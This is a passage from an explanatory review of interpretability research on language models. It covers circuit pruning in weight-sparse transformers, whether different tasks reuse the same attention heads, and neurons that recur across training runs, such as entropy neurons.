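In February 2026 a participant in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a replication, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) also carried. It tested models trained on simple stories on three tasks: matching a pronoun to a name, a simplified version of the name task from GPT-2, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

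The circuits looked interpretable, and one test checked whether they matched what the full model does. It used a nonsense task in which the "right" answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when Leo ran, is". No model would have learned this from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but since pruning can find a small circuit for a nonsense task, it can also find one for a real task that differs from what the full model does.

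Pruning also changed what nodes responded to. One node responded positively to male names in the original model but negatively to female names in the pruned one. Another became a question detector only after pruning. In a pronoun circuit, the full model's head attended from the last token to the name. Pruning removed all the query and key nodes, so the head attended evenly to everything, but it still worked because the remaining value nodes were active only on names. The pruned circuit therefore lacked the step that finds the name, which is much of what a researcher would want to explain.

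The simplified name task gave the clearest failure. After "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", the correct next word is "her". The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so two rules fit equally well: use the pronoun for the first name, or use the opposite of the pronoun for the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right 89% of the time on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs from different starting points, 77 reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender pairs.

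Normalisation is one way a pruned model can get a misleadingly low loss. Before the last step, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Suppose the full model's stream has length 10, with a component of 2 towards the right answer. Rescaling to length 1 reduces that component to 0.2. If a circuit writes only 0.5 towards the answer but its stream already has length 1, the component stays at 0.5. The circuit looks more confident because pruning removed the rest of the stream. When the author held the rescaling at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits generalised better in a large model but worse in a smaller one, so normalisation is not the whole problem.

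The replication replaced pruned nodes with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, whereas OpenAI had used the nodes' average values. The author later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for matching a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. The author limits the conclusion to the pruning method and says the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

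This criticism applies less to OpenAI's bracket circuit than to the figure of 16, because predictions based on the circuit held in the unpruned model. The comparison of circuit sizes depends on the pruning, and the replication calls for repeating it with a method that selects for faithfulness. The OpenAI team had conceded that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard, under which a node declared irrelevant could be set to any value it takes on ordinary text without affecting the answer.

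### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when a single weight matters across the model's whole training distribution, which let them avoid pruning. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those places with short Python functions, such as one that checks whether the current word is *import* or *from*. They generated about 100 candidate functions per weight and kept the best.

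To score a function $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true and measured how much of the damage this undid:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{CE_\varnothing - CE_0}$$

$CE_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $CE_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed, and $CE_f$ the loss with the weight restored where $f$ is true. A function that is true almost everywhere would have high recovery without explaining anything, so they also computed recovery with the weight restored only where $f$ is false, and called this the inverse. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If the loss is still 0.0001 nats above the intact model's when the weight is restored where $f$ is true, and 0.0009 above when it is restored elsewhere, then recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is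 0.9. A weight passed if its score was at least 0.75 and $f$ was true for no more than half the tokens.

| Model | Weights that passed on new text | Weights that passed reliably across ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Its dense counterpart | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights in MLP blocks. The workshop abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports the looser figures. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order. Sparse training clearly helps, though most nonzero weights failed even in the best model.

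Some of those failures probably occur because the allowed descriptions are too limited. One weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the chance of a closing quote while a string is still open. The best function based only on the current token scored −0.98, because a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When functions could also use tokens up to eight positions back, the best scored 0.83. They would still fail to describe a weight that depends on meaning or on much earlier text.

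The method can also reveal finer distinctions within a component that looked simple. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds mainly to numbers and could naturally be labelled "detects digits", but the descriptions of several of its nine nonzero input weights separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. However, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that knowing when a weight matters is not the same as knowing what it computes.

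### From sparse models to ordinary ones

A circuit in a specially trained model is of limited use if ordinary models solve the task differently. The OpenAI team tried to connect a sparse model to a dense one with bridges, which are learned maps between their residual streams at each layer. They trained the sparse model so that its activations would match the dense model's through these maps, and so that a run could start in one model and finish in the other with much the same output.

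They then changed one channel in the sparse model and sent the corresponding change across the bridge to the dense model. Switching the quote-type channel from double to single made the dense model much more likely to produce a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicated whether a line began with a word such as "while" or "if" and so needed a colon at the end. This raised the dense model's probability of a colon, though less sharply. The dense model evidently represents these properties in a form that affects its output. But the sparse model had been trained to imitate the dense model, and the test does not establish that the dense model computes the properties with the same connections. The team calls the work preliminary.

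Comparing the circuits directly gives an unclear answer. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict steps in short logical proofs. Groups of connections overlapped little between a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The ten highest-ranked attention heads overlapped much more, but many heads had tied scores, and this overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random.

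A related experiment suggests why neurons in dense models are hard to describe. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the weights unconstrained but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at once. In this small story-writing model, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction. They then trained an ordinary dense block to imitate one of the sparse blocks, and each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse ones. If ordinary training does something similar, a primitive that occupies one neuron in a sparse model could be spread over many neurons in a dense one, each of which also has other functions.

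The computation required is the main obstacle to studying larger models this way. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, because graphics chips multiply full blocks of numbers far faster than scattered ones. The OpenAI team also could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

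Starting from an existing model takes less compute than training a new one. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 to use as few links between tokens as possible while keeping its loss close to the original 3.48. Only 0.22% of its attention links remained active. Copying a string of letters took 9 heads, compared with 61 before, and the 9 showed a cleaner induction pattern. The same method worked on a model with seven billion parameters. But retraining can change how a model does a task, so the smaller circuit may not be the one the original model used. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead approximated the weight matrices of trained models, with up to 27 billion parameters, as products of sparse matrices. This is part of a wider effort to break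 weights into simpler parts.

Leo Gao wrote in a 2025 forum post about the work that sparse training will probably never produce frontier models directly. The goal is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. The team thinks it is plausible that sparse and dense models of all sizes learn the same circuit motifs. If so, a catalogue of the motifs in such a model would show researchers what to look for in other models. The evidence for this is still indirect. Sparse and dense models have difficulty predicting largely the same tokens, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different random starting points.

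## Do different tasks use the same parts of one model?

A catalogue of motifs will save researchers work only if models use the same parts for many tasks. GPT-2 small also uses its circuit for comparing years to compare prices, but those tasks are nearly the same. The strongest evidence for reuse is still the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found in 2023 between the circuits for two tasks that look quite different, though later work disputes how much such an overlap proves.

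### Names and colours

The first task was choosing the right name in a sentence about giving. The second, Colored Objects, describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Each prompt starts with a solved example so that the model answers with a colour. The team used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, because GPT-2 small did badly on the second task. Even GPT-2 Medium was right only 49.6% of the time, although it always named one of the three colours.

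Both tasks require the model to copy one of several candidates from the text. Path patching showed that it does this in much the same way for both.

| Step | Name task | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Find the repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads find the earlier mention of the name | Largely the same heads find the earlier mention of the object |
| Direct the copying | Three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name | Three content gatherer heads steer the mover heads towards the right colour |
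| Copy the answer | Mover heads raise the logit of the other name | Largely the same heads raise the logit of a colour |
| Lower a rival | A negative mover head lowers the logit of the repeated name | The same head has almost no effect |

The content gatherer heads are the main new part. From the final position, they attend to the object named in the question and write information about it into the residual stream at that position. Blocking these heads' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. Blocking the same attention in three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

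To count the overlap, Merullo and colleagues kept the 2% of heads that mattered most at each stage of path patching. The two circuits contained 32 different heads between them, and 25 of these were in both. The other seven were the three inhibition heads, the negative mover head and the three content gatherers, so the circuits had 29 and 28 heads. Two random sets of those sizes would share about two:

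$$\frac{29 \times 28}{384} \approx 2.1$$

The team also traced circuits for two less similar tasks. The circuit for completing a year had 18 parts, of which three were in the name circuit and four in the colour circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16 parts, of which four were in both the name and colour circuits. This low overlap suggests that 78% is unusual, but it is partly because nine of the parts in each new circuit are MLP blocks, which the name and colour circuits leave out by design. Counting only heads, the year circuit shares three of its nine with the name circuit and four with the colour circuit, and the capital circuit shares four of its seven with both.

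The shared heads have recognisable roles in these circuits too. Induction heads find the digits of the start year, and mover heads retrieve the capital. A mover head that attends to "France" raises the logit of "Paris", apparently because early MLP blocks have added information about France to the residual stream at that position. The head therefore does more than copy the word it attends to.

The overlap shrinks in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads that most affected the answer in each task, and found that the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, four of the top ten heads for the name task in GPT-2 XL also behaved as mover heads on the colour task, and a fifth behaved as a negative mover on both. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks can use the same kind of head without sharing individual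 heads.

### Repairing the colour circuit

The inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects, but they don't help. They attend to all three colours and to the answer in the solved example, with no preference for the wrong colours. Patching them improved the right answer's lead by 1–3%. Merullo and colleagues guessed that these heads would be useful if they attended to the wrong colours, so they forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to put half of their attention on each of the two wrong colours.

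| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. The negative mover's share of the gain is expected, since a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to will help when pointed at the wrong answers. The inhibition heads' share is more informative because it depends mostly on how later heads respond. The mover heads responded as expected from the name circuit. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. One inhibition head also lowers the logits of the colours it attends to, but not by enough to explain the improvement.

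As with the Laundry List, the experimenters supplied the right answer, so the model did not get better at working it out. The repair shows that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works for colours as well as names, but the unmodified model's low accuracy suggests that it mostly fails to use this connection on the colour task. The mover heads are a clearer case of reuse, because they do the same job in both tasks without intervention.

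Merullo and colleagues suggest that information about the question may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use, because the content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a model can have a suitable part but be unable to use it because the part is in too early a layer.

### Counting, months and string operations

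Some tasks have an obvious reason to share parts. To continue "2, 3, 4", "two, three, four" or "February, March, April", the model must find the latest member of an ordered series and produce the next. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) searched for the circuits behind all three in GPT-2 small. Their prompts placed the series in ordinary text, such as sentences about several people's birth months. They removed components one at a time, replacing each one's output with its average output over prompts with the series out of order. They kept a component in the circuit if removing it pushed performance below 80% of the full model's.

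Four heads were important for all three tasks. The table shows how much performance fell when the team removed each one from the combined circuit.

| Head removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Lan and colleagues propose a role for most of these parts. Head 4.4 links neighbouring members of a series. When a prompt had months in order and numerals shuffled, this head attended from months to earlier months but not from numerals to earlier numerals. Head 7.11 passes the information to the final position, where head 9.1 attends to the latest member and helps to promote its successor. The team attributes most of that last step to MLP 9, because removing it reduced performance by more than 90% on every task.

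This is good evidence that the model processes the three series similarly, though the evidence for several of the heads' proposed roles is mainly where they attend. The damage from removing head 0.1 is harder to interpret, because this head is also a duplicate-token head in the name circuit and sits in the first layer, where its output can reach almost every other part of the model. It could do something specific to ordered series, or the model could need it for many kinds of text.

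If tasks are built from shared parts, it might be possible to combine two circuits to perform a third task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this on a model of 58 million parameters that they had trained to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string or reversing it. For each operation, they searched for a small set of individual activations that could perform it with all other activations fixed at their averages. The smallest circuit, for copying, contained 13% of the activations, and the largest contained 39%.

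The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of activations in both divided by the number in either. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols scored 0.42, while random sets of the same size would score about 0.09. But overlap poorly predicted what a circuit could do. The reversing circuit was right on only 1% of swaps, and the swapping circuit was right on 27% of reversals.

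Copying gave clearer signs of a shared step. The circuit for repeating a whole string also copied strings correctly 90% of the time, and the circuit for "echo", which copies a string and then repeats its last symbol, did so 83% of the time. The copy circuit could do neither of the other tasks. These results fit the idea that repeating and echoing both include copying. However, the other circuits contained only 42–57% of the copy circuit's activations, so they may copy partly by other means.

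The team then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that was in either.

| Merged circuits | New task | Accuracy before merging | Accuracy after merging | Change on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6% and 0% | 78% | Repeat 86% to 69%, reverse 96% to 10% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift (move the first symbol to the end) | 7% and 0% | 33% | Swap 94% to 60%, reverse 96% to 45% |

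The gains are striking, but they don't prove composition, because the full model had already learned to echo and shift. Keeping more of its activations could restore part of those abilities, even if echoing is not a combination of repeating and reversing. Mondorf and colleagues similarly suggest that the merger moves the activations into a region the model already uses for another task. The losses on the original tasks also show that the merged circuits interfere with each other.

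### Removing another task's circuit does as much damage

Li and Subramani object that these comparisons do not distinguish a shared method from parts that every task needs. They tested five models with up to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

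Patching every part separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects. Let $a$ be a part's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on an altered prompt with a different answer, and $L$ the log-probability of the right answer. The basic estimate is

$$\text{score} \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

The first factor is how much the activation changes, and the second is how sensitive the answer is to a small change. One of their two methods, integrated gradients, averages this sensitivity over several points between the two prompts. The other, relevance patching, calculates it with modified rules intended to track the effects of real patching more closely. They kept the top 10% of parts for each example, and a task's circuit consisted of the parts kept in at least half of its examples.

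They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on new examples. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop on task *A* after removing the circuit for task *B*, the specificity gap for task *A* is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

For example, suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other five circuits one at a time lowers it by an average of 58. The gap is 2 points, so the addition circuit matters little more to addition than the others do.

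| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit found in the task circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Gap when averages replace zeros | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |
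| Extra damage compared with removing a random set, as a share of normal accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |

Neuron circuits were specific to their task, unlike the circuits of heads and MLP blocks, but few of the neurons that mattered on one example mattered on most others. The neurons that did recur were still important, except on the name task, where removing them left accuracy unchanged. That exception fits the central role of attention heads in GPT-2's name circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also tried features from sparse autoencoders, which behaved much like neurons.

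The overlap between circuits depended more on the method than on the task. Circuits found by the two methods for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while those found by integrated gradients for two different tasks scored 0.56. For comparison, Merullo and colleagues' circuits for names and colours have a Jaccard index of 0.78, and two random sets each containing a tenth of the parts would score about 0.05. A high score can therefore reflect which parts a method tends to select, as well as which parts two tasks share.

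These results contradict the earlier work less directly than they may seem to, because Merullo and colleagues compared only heads, whereas Li and Subramani's circuits include whole MLP blocks. For a typical example, integrated gradients selected about 20 to 24 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 MLP blocks, nearly filling the 24 places available. Two such circuits are bound to overlap, and removing either one destroys most of the model's MLP computation. In the Llama and Qwen models, at least half of each circuit's parts were heads, and the gap was still at most 2.7 points. But the experiment removed heads and MLP blocks together, so it can't show whether the heads alone were specific.

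Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive parts, this time using only the parts that appeared in every example. Removing the shared parts hurt performance the most on every task except addition. Removing the parts exclusive to the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. The exclusive parts for the other five tasks were not strongly specific to those tasks. Addition therefore seems to depend on some parts of its own.

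### Reused steps or general infrastructure?

Li and Subramani do not rule out that the overlap is real reuse. They note that models may develop routines that serve many behaviours, and that these could help them generalise. To find out, one has to look at what the shared parts do. In Llama-3.2-3B, only 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen of them were MLP blocks, which the team did not analyse further. The other three were heads:

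- Head 10 of layer 4 puts 76% of its attention on the marker that opens the text, which carries no information about the task. It appears to be an attention sink.
- Head 21 of layer 9 divides its attention between that marker and the rest of the prompt, where it favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.
- Head 18 of layer 15 puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt. It attends to the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in the name task.

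The layer 15 head is the best candidate for a reusable building block, since it seems to find the words that matter in several kinds of prompt. But the team looked only at its attention, on 16 prompts per task, so what it writes to the residual stream is unknown. The attention sink is better described as infrastructure, since it doesn't explain how the model adds numbers or chooses names.

Some heads are so general that the model breaks down without them. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, set random groups of heads to zero and recorded the model's accuracy each time. They assumed that the effects of removing heads roughly add up:

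$$\text{accuracy} \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in \text{removed}} x_j$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model and $x_j$ is the effect of removing head *j*. The calculation also assumes that only a few heads have a large effect, so about 100 measurements were enough for a model with 1,024 heads. The team found what it calls universal heads, all in the first two layers. Removing one of them from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 81 points on maths, 63 on coding and 38 on general benchmarks. The model then repeated a sentence from its reasoning, or answered every request for code with the same function for testing prime numbers.

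If removing a head makes a model produce gibberish, any method that ranks parts by the damage their removal causes could put that head in most circuits. Two tasks would then share the head without sharing any interesting step. The head's job is also hard to infer, because the model fails at everything without it. One universal head in Llama-3.1-8B attends almost entirely to the start of the text and may help create attention sinks, but Bair and colleagues regard this as tentative.

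After setting the universal heads aside, they found much more specific heads. Removing five of these lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 41 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 61 in Qwen2.5-7B, while the average on four general benchmarks fell by about one point in each model. Removing the five heads found in Llama with word problems also lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60 points. Earlier researchers had found that one of these heads attends to the first number in a calculation and another to the second. The model therefore reuses heads across tasks, and some of them have a job that can be described, though both tasks are in maths. This also fits the exception that Li and Subramani found for addition.

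Tasks can also use the same parts of a model because their questions share a format. In Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, Bair and colleagues found a head needed for two large multiple-choice tests, one on hazardous knowledge and one on a range of academic subjects. Removing it reduced accuracy on both to about the 25% expected from guessing, but left performance on other language benchmarks intact. The tests are more alike in format than in content. Three of Li and Subramani's six tasks are also multiple-choice, so some of the overlap among them could have the same cause.

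### Shared heads that a model can do without

A stronger case for reuse would be a set of heads that affects one kind of behaviour across many subjects without affecting other abilities. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) looked for such a set in Llama-3.1-8B. They studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse words from its prompt even when they are irrelevant. For example, the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" makes the model more likely to continue with "Tokyo". Earlier researchers had found heads that contribute to this tendency and argued that they are largely specific to one relation, such as the one between a country and its capital.

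Zheng and Shi used 19 relations, including the colours of objects, the parts of wholes and the types of animals. For each relation, they searched for the 80 heads whose removal best reduced the effect, and they ran another search on a mixture of all the relations. Let $M$ be the lead of the right answer over the distracting one, in logits. They measured success as

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{heads removed}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}$$

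If the distracting sentence reduces the lead from 5 to 2 and removing the heads brings it back to 5, then $R = 1$. A value above 1 means that removing the heads makes the lead larger than it was without the distracting sentence.

The 80 heads from the mixed search scored 1.46 on average, slightly better than the 1.40 for heads chosen separately for each relation. The mixed set shared about 33 heads with a typical single-relation set, compared with 6.25 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi report that 75 of the 80 appeared in at least one of the 19 single-relation sets, but about 63 would if those sets were random. Comparing heads by how often they recur is a better test. The 80 heads that the single-relation searches selected most often scored 1.35, while rarely selected heads scored 0.08.

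The model does not seem to rely on these shared heads for general processing. With the mixed set removed, it completed ordinary facts almost as well as before and could still correct spelling and translate from examples in its prompt. On average, removing sets chosen for a single relation harmed ordinary completion more. Removing random heads did not reduce the distraction. Zheng and Shi found a similar pattern in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

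Heads found with one relation still worked best on that relation, less well on others of the same family and least well on unrelated ones. The shared effect also depends on many heads, since the top 20 from the mixed search scored only 0.21 and it took all 80 to reach 1.46. Nobody has described what each of these heads does. The 19 tasks cover different subjects, but every prompt has the same form, stating one fact and then asking for a parallel one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one behaviour uses the same heads for many subjects, but weaker evidence that different behaviours use the same parts.

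### The same head in a different role

A head that two tasks share may not do the same thing in both. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared two ways of prompting a model for one task and found that 73% of the heads it associates with representing the task were the same. These shared heads produced the same outputs under both kinds of prompt. Unrelated tasks often used different heads, and when they shared one, its output often differed between tasks.

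Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested this more directly in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* by keeping the information in the prompt fixed. Each prompt stated whether each of three connections between points was present, then asked about one of them. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they added a vector to the stream in an early layer to switch the model from the connection in the question to another one, without changing the written question. Whenever the two connections required different answers, the model gave the answer for the second. In Gemma, two later heads that had responded mainly to the first connection now responded mainly to the second, whose share of their response rose by 79 and 97 percentage points.

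The heads may still have been performing the same function. A head that fetches whichever fact the question asks about would behave this way, just as a mover head copies "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in another. Each head also had little effect on the answer, since restoring either one to its earlier output undid at most 1.6% of the switch.

The same head can affect later parts of a model differently in different tasks, which is more of a problem for the idea of building blocks. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the team nudged a head's output by a fixed amount while the model answered one of two questions about the same connections. The first asked whether two connections formed a path, and the second asked about a single direct connection. On the second question, the nudge had more than twice as much effect on one later head, and its small effect on another changed sign. The pattern of effects also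 differed between the questions in the other four models. Knowing how a head affects later parts in one task is therefore not enough to predict its effect in another, even when the facts are the same.

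## Do separately trained models develop the same parts?

The mover heads that GPT-2 Medium uses for both names and colours might not exist in any other model. How similar we should expect two models to be depends on how they differ. The smallest difference is in the random seed alone, which sets the weights before training. Models of different sizes, or one model at different stages of training, differ more. Models from different families can differ in architecture, training text and tokens.

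### Attention heads under a new seed

Nothing fixes which head in a layer takes on which job, so the same head may turn up under a different number in another training run. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, therefore looked for each head's best match in every other run. On a prompt *p*, a head's attention pattern $A(p)$ is a table of the weights that each token gives to itself and to every earlier token. The cosine similarity of two such tables is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never put weight on the same token. With *N* runs and a set *P* of prompts, the stability of head *h* is

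$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{j}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_h(p),\,A_{n,j}(p)\big)$$

The outer sum covers the other runs *n*, and *j* ranges over the heads in the same layer of run *n*.

The team trained 26 kinds of model from scratch, varying the number of layers (2 to 12), the number of heads, the training method and whether the model had MLP blocks. They trained each kind 50 times, except the two versions of GPT-2 small, which they trained five times each. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was always between 40% and 80% of the way through. GPT-2 small's induction and inhibition heads are in this range, though the team did not sort heads by role. The gap between the most and least stable layers widened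 as models got deeper. Letting heads match heads in other layers raised the stability scores only slightly.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, made heads more stable in the deeper models and in all those without MLP blocks. It barely changed the quality of predictions. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, which fits this result, but the correlation varied widely, from −0.03 to −0.84 among the eight-layer models.

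A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score. Take a text of two tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1. Suppose the second token splits its attention 0.9 to 0.1 in one head and 0.1 to 0.9 in another. The two heads do nearly opposite things, yet their similarity is

$$\frac{1 + 0.09 + 0.09}{1 + 0.81 + 0.01} \approx 0.65$$

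This effect fades in longer texts, which may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found lower stability on longer prompts. But many heads also attend to the first token when they have nothing to retrieve, which can make unrelated heads look alike at any text length.

The score also does not measure what heads write, so it could match a name mover with a negative name mover. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, which does reflect what heads write, was more similar across runs than the attention patterns. However, they used a different similarity measure for the stream, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

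### Neurons that recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed. They recorded activations over 100 million tokens and looked for neurons in different models that were active on the same tokens. With thousands of candidates, some will correlate by chance. The team therefore also measured the best correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons, and subtracted it:

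$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

Here *M* is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation of neuron *i* with a real neuron, and $\bar\rho$ is its correlation with a mixture. If the best real match averages 0.80 and the best mixture averages 0.25, the excess is 0.55. The team called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a cutoff they admit is arbitrary.

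In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The models compared had the same architecture and training data, so the share is likely to be lower for models that differ more.

Most of these neurons were easy to describe. They were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families:

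- Some respond to a single word or fragment, mostly in the first two layers. A subgroup responds to individual letters and to tokens that start with them, and covers 18 of the 26 letters.
- Some respond to the token before the current one, for example when it contains a comma.
- Some respond to how far into the text the current token is.
- Some respond to grammar, such as plurals, negation or verb forms.
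- Some respond to a topic or context, such as medical text or places in Japan.

The team also grouped neurons by their effects. After the midpoint of GPT-2 medium, more and more neurons raise the logits of a set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Near the end, neurons that lower the logits of such sets become much more common. All five seeds showed almost the same pattern, and five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters showed a similar one. The mix of effects at each depth therefore recurs much more reliably than individual neurons do.

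Another group of neurons works through attention heads. A head that attends only to the first token of the text usually outputs very little, so a neuron that increases this attention effectively turns the head off. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the contribution of one such neuron in layer 4 from the input of a head in layer 5, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

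One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had very large output weights but almost no direct effect on any logit. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that it controls how confident the model is, and called it an entropy neuron. (Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability.) Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how such neurons act:

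1. The neuron writes to directions of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions among its 768.
2. This makes the stream longer without favouring any token.
3. The final layer normalisation rescales the stream to a standard length, which shrinks everything else in it.
4. All the logits move closer together, so the probabilities even out while the ranking of tokens stays nearly the same.

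Suppose the useful part of the stream has length 3 and the neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 4. The total length is then 5, so after rescaling the useful part is three-fifths of what it would have been without the neuron. With two candidate tokens, a lead of 3 logits shrinks to 1.8, and the leading token's probability falls from 95% to 86%.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average, once normally and once with the rescaling held fixed. Holding the rescaling fixed made no significant difference to the effect of the replacement for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. The team found similar neurons in GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

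Entropy neurons interact with induction heads. When a text repeats itself, GPT-2 small becomes very confident about the next token, and one entropy neuron becomes more active. Preventing that increase in activity lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. The neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. Forcing three induction heads to attend only to the first token brought the neuron's activity close to its level before the repetition. Two of those heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also in the circuits for names and years.

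Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. These neurons move a model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text. The evidence for recurrence across model families is stronger for entropy neurons. Layer normalisation makes the mechanism behind entropy neurons possible in all these models, but the architecture does not require a model to use that mechanism.

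### Larger models and longer training

A circuit can also persist while its parts change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extracted circuits for the name task, the year task and two grammatical tasks from Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had saved 154 copies of each model over 300 billion tokens of training.

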